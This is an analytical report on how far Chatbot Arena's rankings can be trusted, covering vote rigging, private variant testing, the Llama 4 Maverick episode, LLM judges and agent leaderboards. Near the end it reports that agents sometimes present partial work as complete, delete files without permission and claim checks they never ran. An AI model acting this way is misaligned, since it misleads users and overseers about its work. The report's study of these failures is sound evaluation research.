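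Zhao and colleagues think careless voters may be easier to detect than careless votes, since people tend to agree more about which models are better overall than about single answers. Detecting them requires knowing which votes came from the same person. As Moondra and colleagues point out, the 2025 votes that Arena released don't identify the voter, so outsiders can't run this check.

Careless votes do more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it favors models that write longer answers, and collecting more votes of this kind will not average out the bias.

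### Deliberate false votes

False votes for one model also push its score in a single direction. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done in cooperation with Chatbot Arena's developers, estimated how many an attacker would need to change a ranking. The researchers worked on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes and did not alter the live rankings. They assumed the attacker could recognise the target model's anonymous answers 95% of the time and could vote without limit.

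| Change in rank | False votes | Battles the attacker must start |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. An attacker has to start far more battles than that because the platform chooses the models and the target rarely appears. This makes an attack slower and easier to notice.

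The number of false votes needed to change a model's rank also depends on how many genuine votes it has. If a model has won half of 5,000 battles against equally strong opponents, 150 false wins raise its score by about 10 points. With 50,000 battles, the same 150 raise it by only about one point. New models' scores are the easiest to manipulate, since these models have few votes and the platform shows them more often.

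Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can shift a target model's rank slightly even by voting falsely on two other models, because Arena fits all its scores together. In their main simulation, an attacker who knew every model's name cast 20,000 false votes, a little over 1% of the total. Voting only in the target's battles raised it by about four places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the battles, the gain from voting in every battle fell to between four and six places. Adding 100,000 genuine votes reduced that gain by only about one place.

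Min and colleagues also report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank, but gains of ten places took thousands of votes. Most of the models they targeted were small and ranked in the middle or lower part of the table, where a small change in score can move a model several places.

These studies show what an attacker could do under favorable conditions, not that anyone has done it. Chatbot Arena's developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, although a careful attacker might have gone unnoticed.

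### Arena's defences

By then the site already had bot protection, a limit on votes and a way to look for malicious users. While working with the researchers, its developers were also adding a login system and reCAPTCHA, which tries to tell people from programs. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena described login as optional and promised further statistical checks.

These measures mainly make an attack more expensive. A limit on votes per account forces the attacker to obtain more accounts, and a login tied to an email address or phone number makes each account harder to get. They don't stop someone who can pay many real people to vote. The bot checks were also unreliable, since Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past them in October 2024, all ties to avoid favoring any model. A required login could also put off honest visitors or change what they ask.

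Arena could instead discard votes that look wrong, but this risks discarding honest opinions. Min and colleagues tested a filter that rejected new votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning. The filter cut the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. However, a model that people prefer 75% of the time should lose a quarter of its battles, and this filter would delete all those losses.

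### Testing for abnormal voters

Chiang and colleagues proposed judging a voter's whole record instead of single votes. Their 2024 test compares each vote with past votes on the same two models and calculates

p = (1 + past votes at least as favorable to the second model) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

If the second model won 10 of 99 earlier battles and a new visitor votes for it, p is 11/100, or 0.11. A low p means few people voted that way. Because one such vote doesn't prove anything, the test adds up −2 ln p over all the visitor's votes and flags the visitor if the total is unlikely to arise by chance. Ten votes, each with a p of 0.11, total 44, above the threshold of 35 for ten votes at the stricter of the two settings that Chiang and colleagues tried. The test checks each visitor at five random points within their first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks.

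As written, the formula can flag only votes for the second model as unusual. A vote for the first model always gives a p of 1, even if the second model nearly always wins.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 normal users and 25 abnormal ones, whom they had picked by hand for repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as typing "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them abnormal. The researchers report a true positive rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flagged users who were abnormal. The test caught only 13 of the 25 abnormal users, or 52%.

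The test would also flag more users wrongly on a site where abnormal users are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 voters, and the test performs as it did in the trial. It would flag 52 of the 100 abnormal voters and about 400 of the 9,900 normal ones, so almost nine in ten of the people flagged would be normal. This estimate is rough, since the false alarm rate comes from one error among 25 people.

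The abnormal users in the trial were not trying to avoid detection. The researchers who worked with Arena's developers tested a similar method against simulated attackers. It could identify attackers who voted at random in battles without their target model, but not those who followed the public ranking in such battles, because they voted much like everyone else. Publishing slightly altered scores would make these attackers easier to catch, since they would be copying a ranking that differed from real voters' preferences, but it would also make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

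## How model developers can influence their own ranking

A developer can climb Arena's leaderboard without false votes by tuning a model to voters' tastes, testing several versions and publishing only the best score, or training on the conversations that Arena shares with it. A high rank is valuable because, as Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, people were using Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

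### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The mid-sized one, Maverick, was already second on Arena with 1,417 points, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone could download Maverick's weights, so an open model seemed to have almost caught up with the best closed ones.

Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credited a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version" of the model. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers who read the small print found that Meta had optimized this version for conversation and had not released it.

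Arena responded within days with a statement, which Willison reproduced, saying Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

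A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta also denied a rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, and attributed the uneven quality people had noticed to implementations that still needed work. Willison had been impressed by the second-place ranking, but said the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

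The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. But the policy LMSYS (2024) published a year earlier limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, so Meta's experimental version arguably should not have been listed.

### Many private variants, one public score

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried. Developers can test unreleased versions of a model, called private variants, on Arena under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private variants from Meta on the text-chat site between January and March 2025, compared with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had 43 including those on Arena's site for questions about images.

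Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose chat models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. Their interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, and Arena disputed many of them in a published reply. Arena also has an interest, since it depends on people trusting its scores.

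To find the variants, the researchers used an automated browser to start about 150 battles a day and ask both models who they were. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so this should not have affected the scores. Models with code names such as "kronus", "polus" and "goose" replied that they were Llama, from Meta. Such replies can be wrong, as when several of Arena's own experimental systems said they were ChatGPT, and for two of the Meta variants the researchers had only one reply each. A few mistakes wouldn't change the overall finding, though, and another 14 private models never said who had made them.

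Private testing was already routine two years after Chatbot Arena's launch, when LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones. Singh and colleagues also suspect that private testing explains some quick changes at the top of the leaderboard. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead the next day. Google is unlikely to have built a better model in a week, but it could easily have had several ready.

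The two sides disagree about whether this practice was open. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favored a few large companies. Arena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. The 2024 policy did let developers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw at any time. But it did not mention that one company could test dozens of variants at once, and a small lab reading it could easily have missed this.

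Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested private variants before their research began, and they found no private variants from academic labs.

### Luck and real differences between variants

Choosing the best of several scores can raise a model's published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of a model, and each gets about 1,200 votes, which gives its score a standard error of about 10 points. Some copies will score too high by chance and others too low. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the curve's average, so the best copy should score about 15 points too high.

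New votes gradually reduce this error. If the winning copy gets another 10,800 votes after its release, its earlier, lucky votes make up only a tenth of the total, and the expected error falls to about 1.5 points.

Real variants are rarely identical. One may write longer answers and another may be better at mathematics, so voters may prefer some variants to others. The table adds a case in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. It shows how far the winner's measured score should exceed the average variant's true score, and how much of that gap is luck.

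| Variants tested | Identical variants: luck | Different variants: real advantage | Different variants: luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 28 points | 7 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 36 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 40 points | 10 points |

Luck matters less when the variants differ, because the winner is then more likely to be a model that voters prefer. But the total gain is larger, and new votes don't remove the part that comes from voters' actual preference.

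Singh and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. A list of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. The lower figure is more believable because it requires the variants' measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, whereas the higher one would require 65. For comparison, the top ten models on the text leaderboard in November 2026, which came from several companies, were all within 26 points of each other.

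The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical objection, concerns a version of the simulation that showed a gain of that size, and points out that the gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The 50-point figure also depends on that assumption, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differed.

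For identical variants, the paper's and Arena's estimates are much closer. With 50 copies and 3,000 votes each, the paper's appendix estimates an expected error of about 18 points, while Arena estimates about 11. The appendix uses an approximation that overestimates the error for this number of copies, and the exact average for a bell curve is 14 points. If 36% of votes have no winner, as in the early Arena data, the results vary less and the expected error falls to about 11 points.

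Arena and the researchers still disagree about whether the part of the gain that comes from picking a better model is a problem. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The researchers replied, according to The Decoder, that assuming identical variants is unrealistic. They also showed that a company with weaker models on average can outrank a stronger competitor if it tests many variants and the competitor enters only one.

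Arena is right that people who use the winning variant benefit from the selection if they share the tastes of Arena's voters. But the leaderboard then compares one company's best of 27 variants with another's only attempt, and part of the difference in their scores may reflect how much each company tested. Selection also favors whatever appeals to Arena's voters, including length and formatting. If a company releases a different version from the one it tested, as Meta did, users get none of the benefit.

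### A test with identical models

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the 17-point gap was ordinary statistical noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not evidence of a fault in the scores. However, a developer who tested two identical copies and published only the better score would gain about 6 points on average.

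The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap has a margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other. However, the paper describes these as the highest and lowest scores the two versions obtained, which may exaggerate the gap.

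### Who receives the prompts

Testing more models also gives a developer more data. When a company runs its own model for Arena, it receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated from each company's share of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

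Arena objected that an early version of the paper gave open models only 8.8% of the total, when the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differed mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. The paper now gives 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to others whose weights are available under more restrictive licenses, which together make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. But a share of battles can overstate how much data the makers of open models receive, because another company often runs the model and gets the prompts. Under Arena's rules at the time, the makers could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

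Past prompts are useful to developers partly because many prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close matches. A company with a large collection of recent prompts could therefore prepare for a small part of the next month's votes. It would also learn which languages and subjects were becoming more common, which might help more.

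### Training on Arena conversations

To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same amount of training, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested all three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

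| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the ArenaHard win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The win rate increase is equivalent to about 205 points on the Arena scale. Most of the improvement came from the first 30% of Arena data, so a developer may not need a very large amount.

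Arena objected that the experiment doesn't show anything certain about its leaderboard, because an LLM judged the answers instead of human voters. This is a fair objection, since a model trained on Arena conversations may learn to write in a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The experiment also can't separate the value of knowing what Arena's users ask from the value of learning from good answers, since the training examples contained both. If the Arena examples had better answers than the rest of the training data, they might have helped with any open-ended request.

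Singh and colleagues concluded from MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena. Those scores can't show this, because a multiple-choice exam hardly tests the ability to write a helpful answer. Open-ended prompts from people who don't use Arena would have been a better comparison.

LMArena doesn't regard this kind of training as cheating. In its introduction to the platform, it said it was good when testing and data help developers optimize models for the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable only if Arena's voters share the preferences of other users.

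### Which models appear most often

Arena decides how often each model appears in battles, which affects how much data the model's developer gets. On their busiest days in the researchers' sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of battles. No model from Reka, a small AI company, or the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI appeared in more than about 3%.

These figures exaggerate the usual gap because they are the highest daily rates observed for each developer, in samples of roughly 100 to 200 battles a day. OpenAI's figure comes from GPT-4.5, which appeared in 34 of 100 battles the day after its release. A company with many models and frequent launches has more chances of an unusually high daily rate. Some open models also appeared often, with DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 both reaching about 13%.

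Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gives visitors a better experience. Singh and colleagues would prefer it to choose models by the rule that Chiang and colleagues designed to reduce uncertainty, and they saw no sign that the site was using it. More battles make a model's score more precise and give the developer more conversations to learn from, but they don't raise the expected score.

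Private variants also take up battles that could otherwise compare two public models. Arena's policy requires every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to include only public models. The other 80% can each include one private variant, so up to 40% of the answers that voters judge could come from private variants.

### Models that disappear

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had appeared in almost no battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired, but the researchers say the site had "silently" retired all 205, meaning it had stopped showing them without telling their developers.

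That number is probably too high. The 205 and the 47 add up to more than 243, so some models must be in both groups. The paper's percentages by license type imply that 205 is the total number of retired models and that Arena removed about 167 of them silently, which is still more than two thirds of all 243 models.

Arena had retired about 88% of open models and 80% of closed ones. The gap is modest, and the models' ages might explain some of it, since a site that tests new models has to drop old ones.

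A retired model can still affect other models' scores, because its old votes stay in the calculation. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task, but only 20% on the second. When the researchers retired D at the halfway point, all four models ranked differently than they would have if D had stayed.

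Few real models would have such uneven abilities, but the mix of requests on Arena does change. In the researchers' data, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have gained little in the rankings from that ability.

Retirements would cause a more serious problem if they left two groups of models with no battles linking them, either directly or through a chain of opponents. It would then be impossible to tell from the votes how much stronger one group was than the other. The researchers showed this in a simulation, but they didn't show that it had happened on Arena.

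### Which rules have changed

In its reply, Arena promised to state openly that every developer could test several variants, to mark retired models clearly, and to label a model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes.

The policy that LMArena published in mid-2025 explicitly allowed multiple variants and promised a public list of retired models from 15 June. The October 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, goes further than the third promise by applying the "preliminary" label to scores based on pre-release votes however many variants the developer tested. But it requires only "enough" new votes and no longer gives a number.

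Singh and colleagues had made five main recommendations, and Arena has fully adopted only the last of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Only the developer receives the results |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the site's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportions | No such requirement |
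| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Other changes address the Llama 4 problem. A developer can get a score listed before a model's release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If Arena finds that the released model is different, it removes the score until it can test the public version. The experimental Maverick could not have stayed on the leaderboard under these rules. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep Arena from publishing the score.

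Arena has also dropped a rule that made it easy for developers to adjust a public model for Arena's voters. As late as April 2026, Arena's policy let developers choose a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every request. A developer could have used one to ask for friendlier or better-formatted answers without retraining the model. The October version of the policy no longer mentions this option.

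In mid-2025, Arena promised to release all the votes behind its public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the scores. It now promises only a fraction of the data. Arena still says this is enough for anyone to audit the leaderboard, but a sample only lets people check whether the published scores are roughly right. Developers who test unreleased models, however, still receive conversation data to help improve them. Arena's 2024 policy limited this to 20% of the votes, and the current policy gives no limit.

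Readers can't learn from these rules how many variants a developer tried before publishing a score. Singh and colleagues wanted developers to disclose this number. Disclosing it would reveal little about unreleased products and would let readers estimate how much luck might have contributed to a new model's score.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

In 2024 LMSYS said that Chatbot Arena's only funding came from unconditional gifts of money, cloud computing and access to models. Arena now earns money from the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI labs and other businesses a service called AI Evaluations, which analyses in detail how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin reported that its annualised revenue was $100 million in June 2026, more than triple the December figure. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million from investors.

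The $100 million is a recent rate of sales projected over a full year, so actual revenue could differ. Customers pay for the evaluations they use, and Arena's chief executive has acknowledged that this income is not recurring. A dissatisfied lab could therefore stop buying quickly, which gives Arena a reason to keep its largest customers happy. But labs pay for Arena's evaluations partly because people trust its rankings, and the company would risk that trust by selling better scores. No published evidence suggests that it has done so.

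Arena relies mainly on blind voting and on its published code, data and change log to show that its rankings are independent. These measures would make it hard to alter a score secretly for a customer. They protect less against favoritism in decisions Arena makes before anyone votes, such as which models to test and how often to show them. The policy doesn't explain how Arena divides its limited capacity for private tests, or whether paying customers get more of it. Neither the policy nor Arena's *FAQ* describes any separation between the staff who sell evaluations and those who run the leaderboard.

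Arena keeps a useful log of changes but doesn't always give reasons for them. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, and the log entry includes no reason.

Arena gave a much fuller explanation in September, when it changed how it measures whether AI agents follow users' corrections. The old score rewarded models for fixing their mistakes but not for avoiding them. Arena noted that the newest leading models therefore got no credit for needing fewer corrections. The new method makes sense, but it also benefits the kind of company most likely to buy Arena's evaluations. Outsiders can check its effect if Arena releases the recalculated scores, as it has promised.

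## How human votes compare with automatic benchmarks

The question "How many r's are there in 'strawberry'?" has one right answer, three, and a program can easily check it. Human votes are a poor substitute for this check because a voter who has miscounted may choose a wrong answer, and when both answers are correct, the voter has to judge something else, such as the length of the explanation. A developer who wants to know whether a model can count letters should test it on a few hundred words and compare its answers with the correct counts.

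One question in MultiPref asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift. One model answered it in 356 words and another in 53. The question has no single correct answer to put in an answer key. A program could check the facts in both responses, but it couldn't determine which was more useful to the person who asked. A vote records one person's view of which was more useful, and several votes on the same pair show how much people disagree.

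Neither human votes nor automatic benchmarks suit some Arena prompts. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Greetings have no correct reply, and many of the replies were nearly the same, yet visitors picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all prompts. Most of these choices were probably arbitrary, though a warmer greeting may deserve to win.

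### Cost, speed and repeatability

| | Test with an answer key | LLM judge on fixed prompts | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Correct answers to set questions | Which answer another model prefers | Which answer a visitor prefers |
| Main cost | Writing and checking the questions | Running the judge | Giving visitors free access to models |
| Speed | As fast as the model can answer | Nearly as fast | Depends on how quickly people vote |
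| Can outsiders repeat it? | Yes | Yes, while the same judge is available | No, but they can recalculate scores from released votes |
| Risk of contamination | High once the questions are public | High once the prompts are public | Lower, though some prompts recur |
| Ways to gain without a better model | Train on the questions | Write in a style the judge favors | Write in a style voters favor, publish the best of many variants, cast false votes |

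Arena doesn't pay its voters, who get to use the models in exchange, but hiring people to judge answers is expensive. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analysis of Arena's business, reports that Mercor charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and other experts to grade answers. The graduate students who rechecked early Arena battles spent three to five minutes on each. At that pace, a thousand judgments at Mercor's rates would cost between $3,000 and about $17,000.

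Human votes take longer to collect than an automatic benchmark takes to run, and a new model may need thousands of votes before its score is precise. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a model an automatic rating on real tasks while the votes accumulate. Arena calibrates these ratings against human votes, so AutoEval still depends on them.

### Faulty answer keys

Automatic benchmark scores can be wrong even though they look more objective than votes, because the answer key or the program that applies it may contain errors. This is a particular problem with agents, because the program has to decide whether a whole task succeeded. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, reports that an agent that did nothing scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini on the agent benchmark TAU-bench. Fixing the bugs in another, SWE-bench Verified, changed 24% of the rankings.

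In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software, and the software's own tests check whether the repairs work. People had checked the problems before release, and AI companies routinely published their results on the benchmark, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes the audit behind that decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working repairs. The share is probably lower among the other problems, since models are more likely to fail broken ones. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

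A crowd would not have made these mistakes, but few website visitors could tell whether a fix to a large program works. Someone can find and correct an error in an answer key and then rescore every model, but nobody can do the same for a careless vote because there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

### Imitating Arena with a model as judge

MT-Bench and ArenaHard are meant to produce a ranking like Arena's without human voters. In MT-Bench, every model answers the same 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. This method is simple, but the grades no longer distinguish between models once most models score eights and nines.

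ArenaHard instead has the judge choose between two answers, as Arena's visitors do. Its prompts are difficult requests that people made on Arena. For each prompt, the judge compares an answer from the model under test with one from a fixed reference model, picks the better one, and rates the difference as clear or slight. The model's score is its win rate against the reference.

Using a fixed reference reduces the number of verdicts needed. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on the 750 prompts in the second version of ArenaHard. Comparing every pair of models took 173,250 verdicts from each judge, while comparing each model with one reference took at most 16,500.

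Comparing each model only with a shared reference takes fewer comparisons but loses information about how the models compare with each other. If the reference beats two models on a prompt, that prompt doesn't show which of the two is better. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With o3 as the reference, the verdicts on two models differed on only 45% of prompts on average. With the smaller o3 Mini, the best reference by this measure, they differed on 61%. Models from the middle of the ranking generally made better references than those at either end.

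Even with a good reference model, ArenaHard has too few prompts to reliably separate closely matched models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that if the better model does better on 55% of the prompts where the verdicts on two models differ, an evaluator would need 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 Mini as the reference, the verdicts differ on about 61% of prompts, so the evaluator would need about 1,010 prompts in all. With o3, the total would be about 1,370. A statistical test that also used the distinction between clear and slight wins would need about 930 with a typical reference, which is still more than ArenaHard has.

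### A correlation of 98.6%, then 0.48

In 2024 ArenaHard's developers reported a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found much weaker agreement. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, depending on the reference model, and averaged 0.48. A tau of 0.48 means that the two rankings put 74% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

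The two figures use different scales, since tau is usually lower than other measures of correlation. For scores that follow a bell curve, an ordinary correlation of r corresponds to

tau = (2 / π) × arcsin(r)

An r of 0.986 then gives a tau of about 0.89. Starting instead from Spearman's correlation, another common way to compare rankings, gives almost the same result. Switching from r to tau therefore explains only a small part of the drop from 0.986 to 0.48.

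Most of the difference must come from what the researchers tested. The 2024 figure came from an earlier set of prompts, an earlier judge and the models of the time. A third of the 750 newer prompts ask for creative writing, where judgments of quality may differ more.

The correlation with Arena also depends on which models are tested. Any reasonable judge can tell a leading model from a very weak one, so a test that includes both kinds will correlate well with Arena. If all the models are of similar strength, small errors change their order and the correlation falls, even though the judge is no worse. Many of the 22 models in the newer study were probably close in strength. Some of the errors may also be Arena's, because its scores can't reliably order models that are nearly tied.

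Arena's default scores now correct for length and formatting, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked models by plain win rates. Rankings from an LLM judge biased toward long answers would therefore differ more from Arena's now than they would have in early 2024.

The use of a single reference model probably explains little of the disagreement between ArenaHard and Arena. Rankings based on one reference had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking the same judge produced by comparing every pair of models. Comparing every pair would therefore change ArenaHard's ranking much less than it already differs from Arena's. A developer who wants to know how well ArenaHard predicts Arena today has to measure it again with current models and the judge they plan to use.

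### How often judges and voters pick the same answer

A benchmark can rank models in roughly the same order as Arena even if its verdicts on individual answers often differ from the voters'. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had 17 LLM judges vote on each of 17,325 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The majority choice differed from the visitor's 34% of the time. The judges were not necessarily wrong in these cases, because the visitor may have been careless or had unusual taste. Even the graduate students who rechecked battles often disagreed with the crowd. Still, 66% agreement is not high for a panel of 17, since two random choices would agree half the time.

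Errors like these need not ruin a ranking. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and a judge reverses 34% of their verdicts at random. A's win rate according to the judge is then

0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 ≈ 53%

A still comes out ahead, and with enough prompts the evaluator can be confident of it.

Many LLM judges were trained on similar text and similar human preferences, so a whole panel can make the same mistake, and adding more judges won't correct it. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges also prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, for example, the model would choose them 68% of the time. Using that model as a benchmark's judge would give it an advantage on every prompt.

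Ba and colleagues tried to predict which of the panel's verdicts to distrust, without using any human labels. They gave each item a risk score that combines three warning signs:

- The panel as a whole is close to evenly divided.
- Individual judges' confidence doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- Verdicts change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the instructions.

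The panel was wrong on 19.5% of the half of the Arena items with the lowest risk scores. Since its overall error rate was 34%, it must have been wrong on about 49% of the other half, which is about as often as random guessing would be. Sorting the items with an older method for combining several people's labels worked nearly as well, with a 22% error rate in the lower-risk half.

The researchers ran the same test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. The panel was wrong on 23% of all items but only 6% of the safer half. A confident panel is therefore good evidence that an exam answer is correct, but much weaker evidence of what an Arena visitor will prefer. Ba and colleagues suggest letting LLM judges decide the safer items and sending the rest to people, though on open-ended requests those people may well be divided too.

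### Scoring agents without paired votes

Arena gave up paired votes for its agent leaderboard because a visitor would have to follow two long jobs and inspect both results. Each agent may work for an hour, write thousands of lines of code and produce a folder of files. The platform instead assigns one model at random to each session and measures how the session goes.

The first version of this leaderboard, Agent Arena, used five signals.

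| Signal | Where it comes from | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Approve and disapprove buttons | The user's last click on the task is an approval |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages | The user praises the work more often than complaining about it |
| Steerability | The user's response after asking for a correction | The user accepts the fix |
| Bash recovery | Error messages from typed commands | The agent needs few further commands to recover from its mistake |
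| Tool hallucination | The record of the agent's actions | The agent never tries to use a tool that doesn't exist |

People supply the first three signals and the computer supplies the other two. Nobody compares two answers any more, which brings back the problem of generous and strict graders that led Chatbot Arena to choose pairs in the first place. Random assignment deals with it differently. Over many sessions, each model gets about the same mix of lenient users, strict users, easy jobs and hard ones, so differences in the average result must come from the models or from chance. For each signal, Arena calculates

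effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average for all models is 62%, that model's effect is 8 percentage points. Arena averages the effects across the signals. It also gives recent sessions more weight so the scores can follow changes in the tasks and the competition. But the text leaderboard weights old and new votes equally.

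Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week of Agent Arena sessions, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. The average session had about 16 tool calls, such as running a command or searching the web, and users downloaded more than 50,000 files and other results. Agent Arena is much better than the text leaderboard at measuring performance on long tasks, since most text votes follow a single exchange.

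Its signals can also miss failures. Someone who gives up and closes the page may never click "disapprove", so a model that drives people away could look better than it is. Arena also found that agents sometimes present partly finished work as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who believes the agent may praise it, and the two signals that come from the computer would look normal.

In October 2026 Arena began to measure this kind of behavior directly. Its Alignment Index compares how well 27 models did what their users intended across 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported running checks they had not run.

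User satisfaction is a poor guide to failures like these, because a false report of a successful check is likely to please the user. The session log is better evidence because it shows which commands the agent ran and which files it deleted. The index still depends on people, since their instructions determine what counts as following their intent. But a model that pleases its user by falsely claiming to have finished should lose points on the index, whereas it might gain them on a leaderboard based on votes.

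### Leaderboards and real work

A high Arena score is weak evidence of how a model will do on tests with an answer key. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on Arena conversations, its ArenaHard results improved greatly but its exam score fell slightly. Arena did its own fact-checking and found that the models people preferred were only slightly more accurate. A high score in text chat also doesn't guarantee success at real work.

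Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks 69 models on coding and covers 1,064,228 agent sessions. By 22 November, Arena had revised its signals, and the index listed four: task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and the reliability of typed commands.

The models rank in a considerably different order on the text leaderboard, where Gemini 4 Carbon was first and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on the same day.

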